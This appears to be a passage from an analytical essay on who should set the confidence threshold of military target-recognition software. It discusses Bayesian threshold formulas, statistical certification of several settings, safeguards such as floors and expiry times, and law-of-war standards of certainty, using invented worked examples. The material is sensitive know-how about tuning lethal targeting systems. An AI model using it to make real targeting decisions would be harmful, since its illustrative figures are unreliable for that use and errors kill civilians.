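In Ralston's formula, the threshold depends only on the costs and the ratio of friends to hostiles, while the order of the 54 combinations depends only on how well the sensors perform. Different people can therefore handle different parts of the problem. Testers and engineers measure the sensors' performance, and intelligence staff estimate the ratio as part of their normal preparation for a battle. Ralston leaves the costs to "command authorities", who judge them for a specific time and place.

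This separation is the best theoretical argument for letting commanders set the threshold, because nobody has to know anyone else's job. It also counters part of the case for a fixed setting. A commander who moves the threshold from 81 to 27 chooses a different point on a curve the testers have already drawn, and each combination of readings remains as strong a sign of a target as they found it to be.

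That reply works only if the testers have drawn the whole curve. In the example, the system declares 0.06% of friends hostile. To confirm that rate directly, testers would need about 5,000 passes by friendly aircraft without a wrong declaration. Ralston gets the figure by multiplying the error rates of the separate sensors. Those rates are much easier to measure, but multiplying them is valid only if the sensors err independently.

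Engineers still have plenty of influence. Ralston adds three mediocre sources to the original four: whether an aircraft obeys the airspace rules, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it commit a hostile act. When the system is set to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the added sources cut the share of friends it declares hostile from about 1% to about 0.2%. The strongest combination of readings now has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, so the system could again declare some aircraft hostile when 99% of aircraft are friends.

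NATO has a standard with the same division of labor, called the *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009); a newer edition has since replaced the 2009 one. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, reports that airborne reconnaissance systems and several naval and ground-based air defense systems already use the process. It keeps three kinds of data apart:

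- A matrix for each source holds the probability of every reading it can give, like the sensor table above.
- A "force mix ratio" states how common each kind of object is expected to be in the area.
- A loss table states how bad each label would be for each kind of object.

The software combines the first two into probabilities, calculates the expected loss of each label and recommends the label with the lowest. It switches to a different loss table when the alert state changes from peace to tension, or when an aircraft enters a ship's self-defense zone. The tables can also be more detailed than Ralston's. He counts neutral aircraft as friends, so his model assigns the same loss to shooting down an airliner as to shooting down an allied fighter. Bodenmüller's example has separate columns for civilian and military objects on each side and for those of non-aligned countries.

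In Germany, Stroscher and Schneider built a prototype of the identification process for an air defense control center and ran it with simulated and live data, as they describe in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*. Each combination of circumstances, such as the alert state and the aircraft's position, needs its own loss table, which someone has to prepare in advance. Such systems show that militaries can build software whose settings change with the situation, but not that a commander should be free to enter any number during a battle.

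### What commanders already decide in air defense

US air defense doctrine already gives commanders most of the powers that supporters of this position want them to have. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), labeling an unknown aircraft requires the authority to assign labels and criteria for assigning them. The area air defense commander sets the policy on who may assign labels. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, approves that policy and the criteria. The policy and criteria may need to change during an operation, especially when it enters a new phase.

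Under the same doctrine, commanders want positive identification, from sources such as visual recognition or electronic replies. If they can't get it, they may fall back on procedural identification, which presumes that aircraft following the airspace rules are friendly and may presume that the others are hostile. This raises the risk of friendly fire, and under the doctrine, whether to accept that risk "remains a commander's decision."

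Its example is a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry weapons of mass destruction. A commander might then accept weaker identification so that nothing gets through. By Ralston's reasoning, missing a hostile aircraft would do more harm in such an attack, so the threshold comes down.

Some of the criteria are close to numerical settings. "Formation assessment" means giving one aircraft's label to others that fly with it, based on their relative positions. Someone has to define how close together the aircraft must be. A loose definition could lead to attacks on friendly aircraft and could also protect enemies who fly near them. The doctrine also covers automatic identification on aircraft carriers, Aegis ships and Patriot batteries. Automation saves time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can lead to mistaken identity and attacks on civilians.

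A commander can loosen the identification criteria without loosening control over firing. Doctrine separates the authorities to identify an aircraft, to position forces against it and to attack it. A senior commander can delegate the first two and keep the third. This safeguard matters less if a weapon acts directly on the label than if the threshold only determines what the system shows.

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) counts guidance on combat identification among the area air defense commander's most critical responsibilities. It also warns against keeping too many decisions at the top. It quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that in the first months of the war in Afghanistan, an overloaded approval process for targets slowed attacks, and fast-moving targets sometimes got away. A threshold that only a distant headquarters may change could cause similar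 delays.

These texts are older editions, and a new joint version came out in April 2023. The basic concept evidently survived, since the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists one change to the definition of combat identification, from "attaining" an accurate characterization to "achieving" one.

Doctrine is weaker evidence for the commander's position than it may seem. The criteria it describes are mostly rules and decision trees, and nothing in it requires a program office to build an adjustable confidence threshold. Another limit is that it covers aircraft, which can carry transponders and follow assigned corridors. Trucks usually do neither, so it is probably much harder to estimate what share of unidentified vehicles on a road are hostile than to make the same estimate for aircraft in controlled airspace.

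Outside air defense, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends in *AI for Military Decision Making* that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI decision support. A commander could have that control without being able to change the threshold.

### Whether anyone can put a price on the errors

Ralston acknowledges that the costs in the formula are subjective. A commander would have to weigh the payload of the attacking aircraft, the vulnerability of their likely targets, the quality of other defenses, and the military and political consequences of killing friendly forces. Ralston thinks analysts could quantify some of this but could probably never eliminate the need for judgment. Two commanders in the same position might assign quite different costs.

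A fixed threshold also has this problem, since any threshold implies a judgment about costs. Ralston sees it as an advantage that his method makes such hidden assumptions visible. If a commander explicitly sets a factor of 9, a superior or a lawyer can at least question it.

The numbers don't have to be exact either. In the base case, any threshold between 54 and 202.5 produces the same "hostile" declarations, because no combination of readings falls in between. The cost factor could be anywhere from 6 to 22.5 without changing any of them. This tolerance is partly due to the small size of the example. A modern recognizer produces finely graded scores, so every small change in the threshold affects some objects. Ralston lists sensitivity to the assumed costs as a topic for further research.

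People can also get help choosing the numbers. Krüger and Ziegler (2008), in *User-oriented Bayesian identification and its configuration*, use findings from cognitive psychology to elicit from experienced operators the values needed to adapt the NATO process to a new scenario. Commanders who would rather not assign numerical values to errors could set limits on performance instead, as *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* proposes. Ralston also has a variant that caps the error rates.

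An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point raises a more basic objection, that the balance between missed threats and wrongful attacks is "not a situational judgment to be made in the field". It argues that the military should settle the balance in advance, based on its doctrine and rules of engagement and with clear legal and political accountability, because individual operators can't answer such questions consistently.

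This is a good argument against letting each operator choose a threshold for each target. It is weaker against a theater commander, who can set a single threshold for all units in the rules of engagement before a mission starts. That would also settle the balance in advance. But the objection becomes stronger again if the commander changes the threshold every few days, because units may then be using different versions of it.

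### When the sensor figures are wrong

Ralston says accurate figures on sensor performance are probably the hardest thing to obtain. Performance varies with range, altitude and the angle from which a sensor sees the aircraft, and he doubts that anyone could measure every combination. He suggests using an expert panel's consensus as a stopgap. Stroscher and Schneider found with their prototype that live data don't behave as the specifications suggest, and that setting the parameters well takes intensive testing.

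Bad sensor data undermine a fixed threshold just as much, since the program office relies on the same tests. The more specific danger for the commander is a correlation between sources that the commander doesn't know about. Suppose the network report comes from another unit that observed the same aircraft with the same kind of recognizer, and therefore adds no new evidence. The two strongest combinations then both fall to 2.25 × 5 × 6 = 67.5, which is below 81. The correct policy would be never to declare hostile, but the software would continue to do so because it counts the same evidence twice. The commander could not detect this error from the threshold setting. Ralston notes that reports on a network may reflect earlier observations by similar sensors, but he leaves such correlations out of his example.

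Errors in the estimated mix seem less dangerous. In a feasibility study, Stroscher and Schneider examined how imprecise prior data affect the result and called the answer satisfactory, provided that the sources are well understood and contribute to identification. With the weights Ralston gives to errors in his example, the "hostile" declarations stay the same as long as friends make up between about 86% and 96% of the unknowns. An intelligence officer who estimates 90% when the true share is 95% does no harm, but if the true share is 99%, about a third of the unknowns declared hostile will be friends.

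### Whether commanders would understand the scale

Confidence scores are easy to misread near the top of the scale. Thresholds of 0.988 and 0.9989 look almost the same, but the second requires eleven times as much evidence. An officer who raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 to be "a bit more careful" may not know how many fewer declarations the system will make.

Another mistake is to count the same fact twice. A commander who knows that nearly all the aircraft in the area are friendly might enter 99% as the friendly share and then, for the same reason, raise the penalty for a wrong declaration. These are separate quantities in the mathematics, but a tired officer may confuse them.

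Evidence also suggests that senior officials misjudge probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The participants were students at institutions such as the U.S. National War College, so some may later hold the commands in question. They were heavily overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

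If a commander made an error of that size, believing that 90% of the unknown aircraft are hostile when the truth is 60%, the formula would give a threshold six times too low. Friedman's participants judged statements about the world rather than radar tracks, so nobody knows whether they would be as far off in estimating a mix of aircraft. But they were especially prone to false positives, which in air defense can kill a friendly crew.

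Commanders could set the threshold without working with the scale directly. They could enter the mix of friends and hostiles and how serious each kind of error is relative to the other. The software could then calculate the threshold and show the consequences in plain numbers, such as "about 5 friends and 128 hostiles declared hostile per 10,000 unknown aircraft". If the result was "never declare hostile", the commander could decide whether that was the intention. The display would be only as accurate as the sensor figures behind it, though, and it might make doubtful figures look reliable.

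Overconfidence is no reason to prefer engineers either. Friedman notes that the general public widely shares the officials' biases, so program offices are unlikely to be free of them. He also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. A command could take some of the guesswork out of estimating the mix of aircraft by counting recent tracks it identified, although the unidentified tracks may well have a different mix.

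## The case for adjustment inside tested limits

A commander who misjudges the mix of aircraft can do less damage if the software accepts only thresholds that testers have checked. This is the reason for a compromise between a fixed threshold and a free choice, in which testers certify several thresholds, a higher headquarters sets a floor for the theater, and the commander chooses any certified threshold at or above the floor.

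If the certified settings ran from 0.93 to 0.99, a headquarters worried about refugees on the roads might set the floor at 0.95. A unit commander could then switch between 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 overnight, with no new trials. The headquarters could later lower the floor to 0.93 on its own authority, but it would need more testing before lowering it to 0.90.

Adjustment within tested limits is meant to keep the evidence that supports a fixed threshold while avoiding the six-week wait for a new one. Whether it can do both depends largely on how much testing several settings need.

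### Certifying several settings with one test

If testers log the software's best guess in every trial, they can use the same trials to test every threshold. But in a test at 95% confidence, a threshold that exceeds the error limit has up to a 5% chance of passing. If five thresholds exceed the limit, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%, and a commander free to choose any threshold that passed might pick that one.

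Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to prevent this that works with any recognition model:

1. Testers list the settings in advance. For each one, they start from the null hypothesis that its error among declarations is above the limit.
2. They calculate a p-value for each setting, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
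3. They certify the settings whose p-values are small enough, after a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad setting at 5% or less.

If k of n declarations are wrong and the error limit is α, the p-value is a sum of binomial probabilities:

p = Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k

With no errors this reduces to (1 − α)^n, the formula that gave 299 declarations for a limit of 1%.

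The simplest correction splits the 5% allowance equally among the settings. With five settings, each needs a p-value of at most 1%, which takes 459 declarations without an error instead of 299. The number required grows slowly as settings are added, reaching 986 for 1,001 settings, which is how many Angelopoulos and colleagues use in one of their experiments.

Testers can give each setting the full 5% allowance if they fix the order of the tests in advance, usually from the strictest setting to the loosest, and stop at the first failure. They can then certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

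Suppose testers run the invented recognition system from the earlier examples on 5,000 objects, with a limit of 2% on error among declarations:

| Threshold | Declarations | Wrong | Error among declarations | p-value | Equal split | Preset order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | below 0.001 | certified | certified |
| 0.97 | 1,750 | 15 | 0.9% | below 0.001 | certified | certified |
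| 0.95 | 2,250 | 27 | 1.2% | 0.002 | certified | certified |
| 0.93 | 2,600 | 39 | 1.5% | 0.036 | not certified | certified |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 60 | 2.0% | 0.53 | not certified | not certified |

The preset order gives the commander one more setting from the same data. The 95% confidence covers all the certified settings at once, so the commander can choose among them for any reason, even after seeing the test results.

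Starting with the strictest setting can fail because strict settings produce few declarations. If the limit were 1% and the test had only 1,000 objects, the threshold of 0.99 would yield about 200 declarations. Even if all of them were right, the p-value would be 13%, above the 5% allowed, and testers would have to stop before certifying anything. They could start at a looser setting instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, each with a share of the 5%.

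A single error limit would bring back the problem of one setting for every mission, but testers can avoid this by checking two limits, 5% and 2%. All five settings in the table easily meet the 5% limit. If testers put those five checks before the 2% checks in the order, the added checks don't affect the 2% results, and the headquarters could set a floor of 0.90 for units under attack and 0.93 for the rest.

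Sharing trials also saves money. The three fixed versions discussed earlier, with coverage of 60%, 35% and 20%, needed about 2,850 trials in total. A shared test of about 1,500 trials could certify all three settings at a limit of 1%, provided the system made no errors at the strictest setting, at most one at the middle setting and at most three at the loosest. This works only if the settings are for the same conditions.

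The method assumes that cases in the field are independent and come from the same population as the test cases. In the harder theater of the first example, error at 0.90 rose from 2% to 6%, and no one could have predicted the increase from the test results. The published experiments don't test this assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier that could abstain, but the images for certifying and for checking came from the same collection. Their error limit was 15%, far looser than a targeting program would likely accept.

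### Limits on errors instead of prices

Certification needs an error limit, but it doesn't require anyone to say how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Two older designs for target recognition have the same advantage.

Ralston's main model assigns a penalty to each error, but he also describes a version with caps. In that version, the system must label fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft "hostile" and fewer than 1% of hostile aircraft "friend". It works down his ranking of combinations of sensor readings, adding each one to the "hostile" list until the next would break the cap. It builds the "friend" list the same way from the bottom of the ranking, and leaves anything in between unlabeled.

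With the four sensors in his example, this puts seven of the 54 combinations on the "hostile" list and twelve on the "friend" list. The system then labels 49% of hostile aircraft and 62% of friendly ones correctly. Half of the hostile aircraft and more than a third of the friendly ones get no label. Ralston concludes that even mediocre sensors can keep errors low, but that the system will then often declare nothing.

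His caps apply to friendly and hostile aircraft separately, so testers can check them without knowing how many of each the theater will contain. But they don't limit the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong. With the same sensors and caps, that share is 2% if half of the unknown aircraft are friends, 15% if 90% are, and 66% if 99% are. A headquarters that wants to keep it low would have to raise the floor as the proportion of friends grows. Testers could certify the error rates for each type of aircraft, and the headquarters could recalculate the floor whenever its intelligence estimate changes.

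In his 2005 dissertation, Laine limits abstentions as well as errors. His optimization selects the sensors, the rule for combining them and the thresholds that together identify the most real targets within those limits. He applied it to radar data at four levels of correlation between sensors.

A cap on abstentions limits the strict end of the range, just as a cap on errors limits the loose end. In the table above, a cap of 60% of objects would exclude the thresholds 0.97 and 0.99. If testers had used the preset order, the commander could choose only between 0.93 and 0.95.

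Laine also reports the percentage of possible thresholds that meet all the limits, as a measure of a system's robustness. The same figure would show how much freedom the compromise offers. If only 1% of thresholds qualify, the threshold is almost fixed, whoever formally controls it.

### Adjustable controls in existing weapons

The Navy's Aegis air defense system already has settings that a ship's crew adapts to the region. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper written at the Naval War College, describes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that sort radar tracks by features such as range, altitude, speed and response to an electronic query. Operators write these rules before a deployment, based on the characteristics of likely threats, and should update them when the ship moves to another area.

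Aegis can go from detecting a target to launching a missile without human help, but the Navy requires a person to approve the launch. A keyed switch can disable the launchers. The commanding officer may delegate some tasks but, by strong custom, keeps the decision to use lethal force.

Aegis combines local adjustment with a hard stop. It gives crews more freedom than the compromise would, because they write rules instead of picking from a certified list, but that freedom makes the system harder to understand. According to Montgomery's interviews, operators distrust Aegis partly because they don't know how the doctrine statements interact.

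Recognition software could have a similar problem if it has several thresholds, as Kerns's tool does. Three thresholds with five settings each make 125 combinations. Under an equal split, each combination would need 779 declarations without an error to show that it meets a 1% limit. Few commanders could keep track of what all 125 do. A short list of certified combinations would be easier to test and use.

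Commanders can also limit where and for how long a weapon searches. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the United States has restricted both for weapons that find their own targets. Pentagon leaders never fielded one such weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, proposes that such weapons act only within authorized legal, operational, spatial and temporal bounds. He doesn't list a confidence floor, but one would fit well among these bounds.

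### Two proposals that use confidence scores

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, comes closer to the idea of an adjustable threshold. It lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, which program offices could turn into contract requirements and commanders could use as a checklist before an operation.

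One question for future designs is whether an operator can select the minimum confidence level that the system must reach before it acts without approval. Another is whether the software can prohibit force when its confidence in an identification is below a minimum the commander has set. These questions are not evidence that any fielded system has such a control.

Stumborg and colleagues also ask whether the commander, or another commander with delegated authority, can override an abstention. Unlimited overrides would make the compromise's floor nearly meaningless. Overriding is still safer than lowering the threshold if someone looks at the object each time, but that protection disappears if overriding becomes routine.

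Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff doubt that commanders would find it intuitive to express the risk they accept as a confidence threshold. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, published through West Point, they instead propose a dial that commanders would use to set their risk tolerance. A controller would combine that setting with the software's confidence in each target to determine how much human checking the target needs.

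The controller classifies both inputs as low, moderate or high, then applies nine rules. If both are low, people verify every step. If both are high, the software carries out all the steps except the last, in which an officer decides whether to authorize the attack. The categories overlap to avoid sudden jumps, so a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate.

The dial avoids the misleading scale near 0.99 but hides the threshold. The design treats the software's score as the probability of being right, although many raw scores are not probabilities. It also includes no minimum threshold set by a higher headquarters. Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

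These gaps don't rule out a dial for setting the threshold. Testers could limit the dial to five marked positions and certify each one, since the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues works for any adjustable setting. A headquarters could then block the riskiest positions.

### Safeguards on changing the setting

Some of the safeguards that would make the compromise work resemble existing practice, but all of them are still proposals as controls on a confidence threshold.

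| Safeguard | How it would work | Closest documented practice or requirement | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked floor | The software refuses any threshold below the floor | Keyed launch switch on Aegis ships | Minimum confidence set by the commander (Stumborg and colleagues) |
| Second approval | A higher commander must agree before a unit goes below its usual setting | Limits on who may loosen rules of engagement | Overrides only by the commander or a delegate (Stumborg and colleagues) |
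| Expiry | A looser setting lapses unless someone renews it | Time limits on weapons that search for targets (Work) | Expiry times for selected targets (Stumborg and colleagues) |
| Logged changes | The system records each change, the time and the person responsible | None described for thresholds | Records of all commands and of the accountable commander (Stumborg and colleagues) |
| Retest triggers | Listed changes in the system or theater suspend the certificate | Monitoring under Directive 3000.09 | A list of retest conditions for users (Stumborg and colleagues) |

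Requiring a second person's approval makes most sense for lowering the threshold. A commander who sees civilians on a road should be able to raise it at once, as long as the crew can handle the additional undecided objects. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so it is unlikely to require a second approval for a threshold change. Program offices or theater commanders would have to impose that rule themselves.

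If a looser setting expires in the middle of an attack, the system may start to abstain when abstaining is most dangerous for the unit. Stumborg and colleagues pair their expiry times with an alert to the operator, which would help here too. The setting could also expire at the end of a mission instead of at a fixed hour.

Retest triggers are only useful if a unit can notice them. A unit often can't measure its error rate in combat, but it can always count abstentions. In the harder theater of the first example, coverage at 0.90 fell from 60% to 40%. A drop of that size would be an early and easily obtained warning that conditions no longer match the test. Steady coverage doesn't show that conditions still match, since errors can increase without changing it.

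### Whether the loosest setting would become the usual one

An obvious objection is that commanders would set the threshold to the lowest permitted value and leave it there. An attack that gets through can kill a commander's own people, and investigators would ask why the system was stricter than it had to be. Wrong identifications often go undiscovered, so commanders would have less reason to worry about setting the threshold too low.

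Engineers may lean the same way. In their work on labeling images, Angelopoulos and colleagues say they would usually pick the loosest certified threshold, because it finds the most objects. That threshold is also the most likely to have been certified wrongly, because error usually rises as the threshold falls. In the invented test, 0.93 passed with a p-value of 0.036 and 0.97 passed with a p-value of about 0.0001.

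Experience with air defense is mixed. Aegis crews use the system more cautiously than its design allows, and Montgomery thinks they may be too cautious. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer that is lost because its crew has less than five seconds to react. Patriot crews used an automatic mode in the 2003 Iraq war, and the Army kept it in use after the first deadly friendly-fire incident. Operators were told to stop using the fully automatic modes only after a Navy pilot died.

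Montgomery attributes the difference partly to the missions. Patriot crews had a narrow task and a known type of threat, while a mistaken launch by an Aegis ship could start an international crisis. A ship's captain also answers personally for the decision to fire, whereas many Patriot operators were junior and inexperienced. This suggests that commanders won't always choose the loosest setting, especially if they expect to answer for mistakes. But it is weak evidence about confidence thresholds, because Navy doctrine requires much of the caution on Aegis ships rather than leaving it to captains.

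If the objection is right, the compromise gives the same result as fixing the threshold at the floor. In the invented test, a unit that always used 0.93 instead of 0.97 would make 24 more wrong identifications and 826 more correct ones per 5,000 objects. That could be worse than the stricter setting a program office might have fixed, so a headquarters should set the floor only at a level it would accept for everyday use.

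The headquarters could also start every mission at a stricter default, so that units must deliberately choose to use the floor, and check the logs to see how often they do. If they use the floor as often on quiet days as during attacks, they are not adjusting to conditions, and the headquarters might as well fix the threshold itself.

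## How sure the law requires an attacker to be

A headquarters needs to know the legal minimum before it sets a floor for everyday use. The law of armed conflict sets one, but no treaty expresses it as a number, and states disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack.

### The duties to verify, to presume and to weigh

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Attackers may direct force only at military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

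Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This is a duty of effort. An earlier draft would have required attackers to "ensure" correct identification, but delegates rejected that as unrealistic (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the risk to friendly troops and the other demands on surveillance aircraft. A high confidence score therefore doesn't satisfy the duty by itself. If a drone could easily take another look, the attacker should generally wait for it, even if the software reports 95% confidence.

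If a person's status is still in doubt after this effort, that person counts as a civilian under Article 50. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. West Point law professors Nasu and Watts write in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that vehicles generally fall outside that presumption. But the rule for persons still protects the driver and passengers, so an attacker can't ignore doubt about a truck.

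Articles 51 and 57 also forbid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality applies even if the attacker is certain that the target is military.

By 2023, 177 states had ratified the treaty, but the United States and some other military powers had not. Customary law, which grows out of states' consistent practice, can still bind states that have not ratified a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, considers the duty to verify part of customary law. The presumption of civilian status is more contested, and Nasu and Watts call its standing in customary law unsettled.

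### How much doubt is too much

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, found from the negotiating records that the delegates never agreed on how much doubt protects a person. States have since adopted their own standards. Sari lists several, and the law professor Adil Haque adds the Dutch one in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*.

| State | Standard |
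|---|---|
| Netherlands | Any uncertainty protects the person |
| France, Spain | Attackers need "reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" protects the person, and the commander's duty to protect troops still applies |
| United States | Attackers need an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

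Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a probability, which is just over 50%. "Reasonable certainty" could mean 80% or 95%. States can also change their wording. When France ratified the treaty in 2001, it said only substantial doubt protects a person, but its current manual requires reasonable certainty.

The first edition of the US Law of War Manual, published in 2015, rejected the presumption of civilian status. In *Misdirected*, Haque (2017) called this position unreasonable and dangerous. The Department of Defense reversed it in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Department described this as a "legal duty" and added a section on verification. A footnote warns against reading the presumption as courtroom rules of evidence.

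Nasu and Watts object that the revision goes further than the treaty, because the presumption applies from the start and not only in cases of doubt. In *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a companion post on Articles of War, a lawyer who had advised on attacks under the old wording complains that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status but can't tell them what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption. If software has an engagement threshold, someone has to enter that degree of certainty as a number.

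Nasu and Watts also ask whether a higher command could overcome the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. A threshold in the rules of engagement would do something similar, since headquarters would decide in advance how much evidence is enough. The revised passage doesn't settle whether that is allowed.

### A standard that moves with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one fixed level. In their view, the law tolerates more uncertainty about a valuable target than about a minor one, and less uncertainty when a mistake would do more harm. They express this as an inequality:

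value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three factors: the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon destroys the target, and how closely that destruction is linked to the desired effect. For example, killing a commander whom the enemy can replace within a day may achieve little. The probability of unintended harm is the probability of a wrong identification multiplied by the probability that the weapon works.

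If the weapon is equally likely to work in both cases, that factor cancels out and the inequality becomes

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ (V × N)

Here p is the probability that the identification is right, H is the harm a mistaken attack would do, V is the value of the desired effect, and N is the link between destruction and that effect. This is essentially Ralston's cost factor.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas mechanically, because nobody can measure these values precisely. Their claim about the direction in which the standard moves is better supported. ICRC guidance from 2009 also makes the acceptable level of doubt depend on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a wrong decision would do.

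The formula's weakness is that it can permit very low certainty. If the effect is worth four times as much as the harm, an attacker needs to be only 20% sure, and at that level four out of five attacks would hit the wrong target. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but they don't try to say how much more certainty an attacker needs.

### A fixed minimum under the sliding scale

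Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, proposes a minimum level of certainty: soldiers may not intentionally kill someone unless they reasonably believe the person is a combatant. In a later article for Just Security, he describes the minimum as a belief based on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the stakes.

One of his examples involves a soldier and three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents, which is the highest level of certainty in the example. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" of this. A reasonable belief, the minimum, is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger group.

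Above the minimum, Haque gives extra weight to wrongful killing, because he considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) argues that this counts the same moral distinction twice. She would define the minimum as a preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. Her version would be easier to build into software, since a preponderance roughly means a probability above 50% and nobody has to decide what a recognition system believes.

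Haque's minimum also requires evidence reliable enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgment. A confidence threshold can't guarantee this, because a recognizer might give a score of 0.85 to a type of vehicle that was in neither its training data nor its tests. On Haque's view, even a score that high could be too unreliable to support an attack. This is a good legal argument for keeping commanders within the tested range.

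In September 2015, airstrikes by the coalition fighting ISIS destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul and killed four people. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone video, spread over three days, in which unarmed men opened a gate for arriving vehicles. The coalition's report described this as "access control". Haque points out that the footage fit a civilian home equally well, so its likelihood ratio was about 1 and it should not have made anyone more confident. The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque thinks the disclosed facts don't meet even his minimum, though he acknowledges that parts of the file remain secret. A stricter threshold would not have helped much if analysts had already counted neutral evidence as incriminating.

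Schmitt and Schauss summarize a proposal by another law professor, Geoffrey Corn, for a separate standard for each kind of target, modeled on US search-and-seizure law. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack ordinary military equipment in a conventional war. Attacking objects normally used by civilians would require "probable cause", and attacking civilians who take part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. The highest standard, similar to "clear and convincing" proof, would apply to unconventional targets outside areas of active hostilities. A program office could turn these tiers into a short list of certified settings more easily than it could a continuous scale. But the two lowest tiers would probably fall below Haque's minimum.

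### The same 85% in a desert and beside a clinic

Suppose, using invented values, that recognition software gives an 85% probability that a vehicle is military. A mistaken attack does 3 units of harm if the vehicle is alone in a desert, where only its occupants are at risk, and 9 units if it is beside a clinic, where patients would die too. Destroying a supply truck is worth 1 unit, and destroying a rocket launcher about to fire on a town is worth 12.

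| Suspected target | Place | Certainty required by the sliding formula | Certainty required with Haque's minimum and wrongful harm counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | Desert | 75% | 86% |
| Supply truck | Beside the clinic | 90% | 95% |
| Rocket launcher | Desert | 20% | above 50% |
| Rocket launcher | Beside the clinic | 43% | 60% |

Haque doesn't assign a number to the extra weight of wrongful killing, so the doubling is only an illustration. Under both approaches, 85% is enough for the launcher in either place but not for the truck beside the clinic. It is also enough for the truck in the desert unless wrongful harm counts double, in which case it falls just short. Haque's minimum has no effect at 85%, but it would matter if a commander wanted to attack a suspected launcher in the desert on a score of 0.40.

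A literal reading of the Dutch standard would rule out all four attacks, since a 15% chance of error is some uncertainty. That would make a fixed threshold simple to choose, but few systems could meet it. Norway's minimum of just over 50% would not rule out any of the four, although Nasu and Watts note that the Norwegian manual also weighs doubt against the importance of the attack.

These percentages cover only doubt about identity. The duty to verify may forbid an attack on the truck in the desert even under the sliding formula. If a drone can follow the truck for an hour and nothing is lost by waiting, an attacker who strikes at once hasn't done everything feasible to verify the target. There is no time to wait like this when the target is a launcher about to fire.

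When the truck is beside the clinic, the attack must also be proportionate. The identity calculation includes harm to the patients only if the software is wrong, which is 15% of the time, but the explosion would kill them even if the truck were military. Being 99.9% sure about the truck would not reduce that harm, so the attack could be unlawful at any threshold.

The score may also overstate the probability that a vehicle near the clinic is hostile. If the score is based on half of all unknown vehicles being hostile, but only a tenth of those near the clinic are, the real probability is about 39%. That is too low to justify attacking either target there, even under the more permissive formula.

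### One object and an average score

Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still check whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one classified. He cites the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, in which appeals judges held that the status of the people targeted had to be established incident by incident, rather than judging attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

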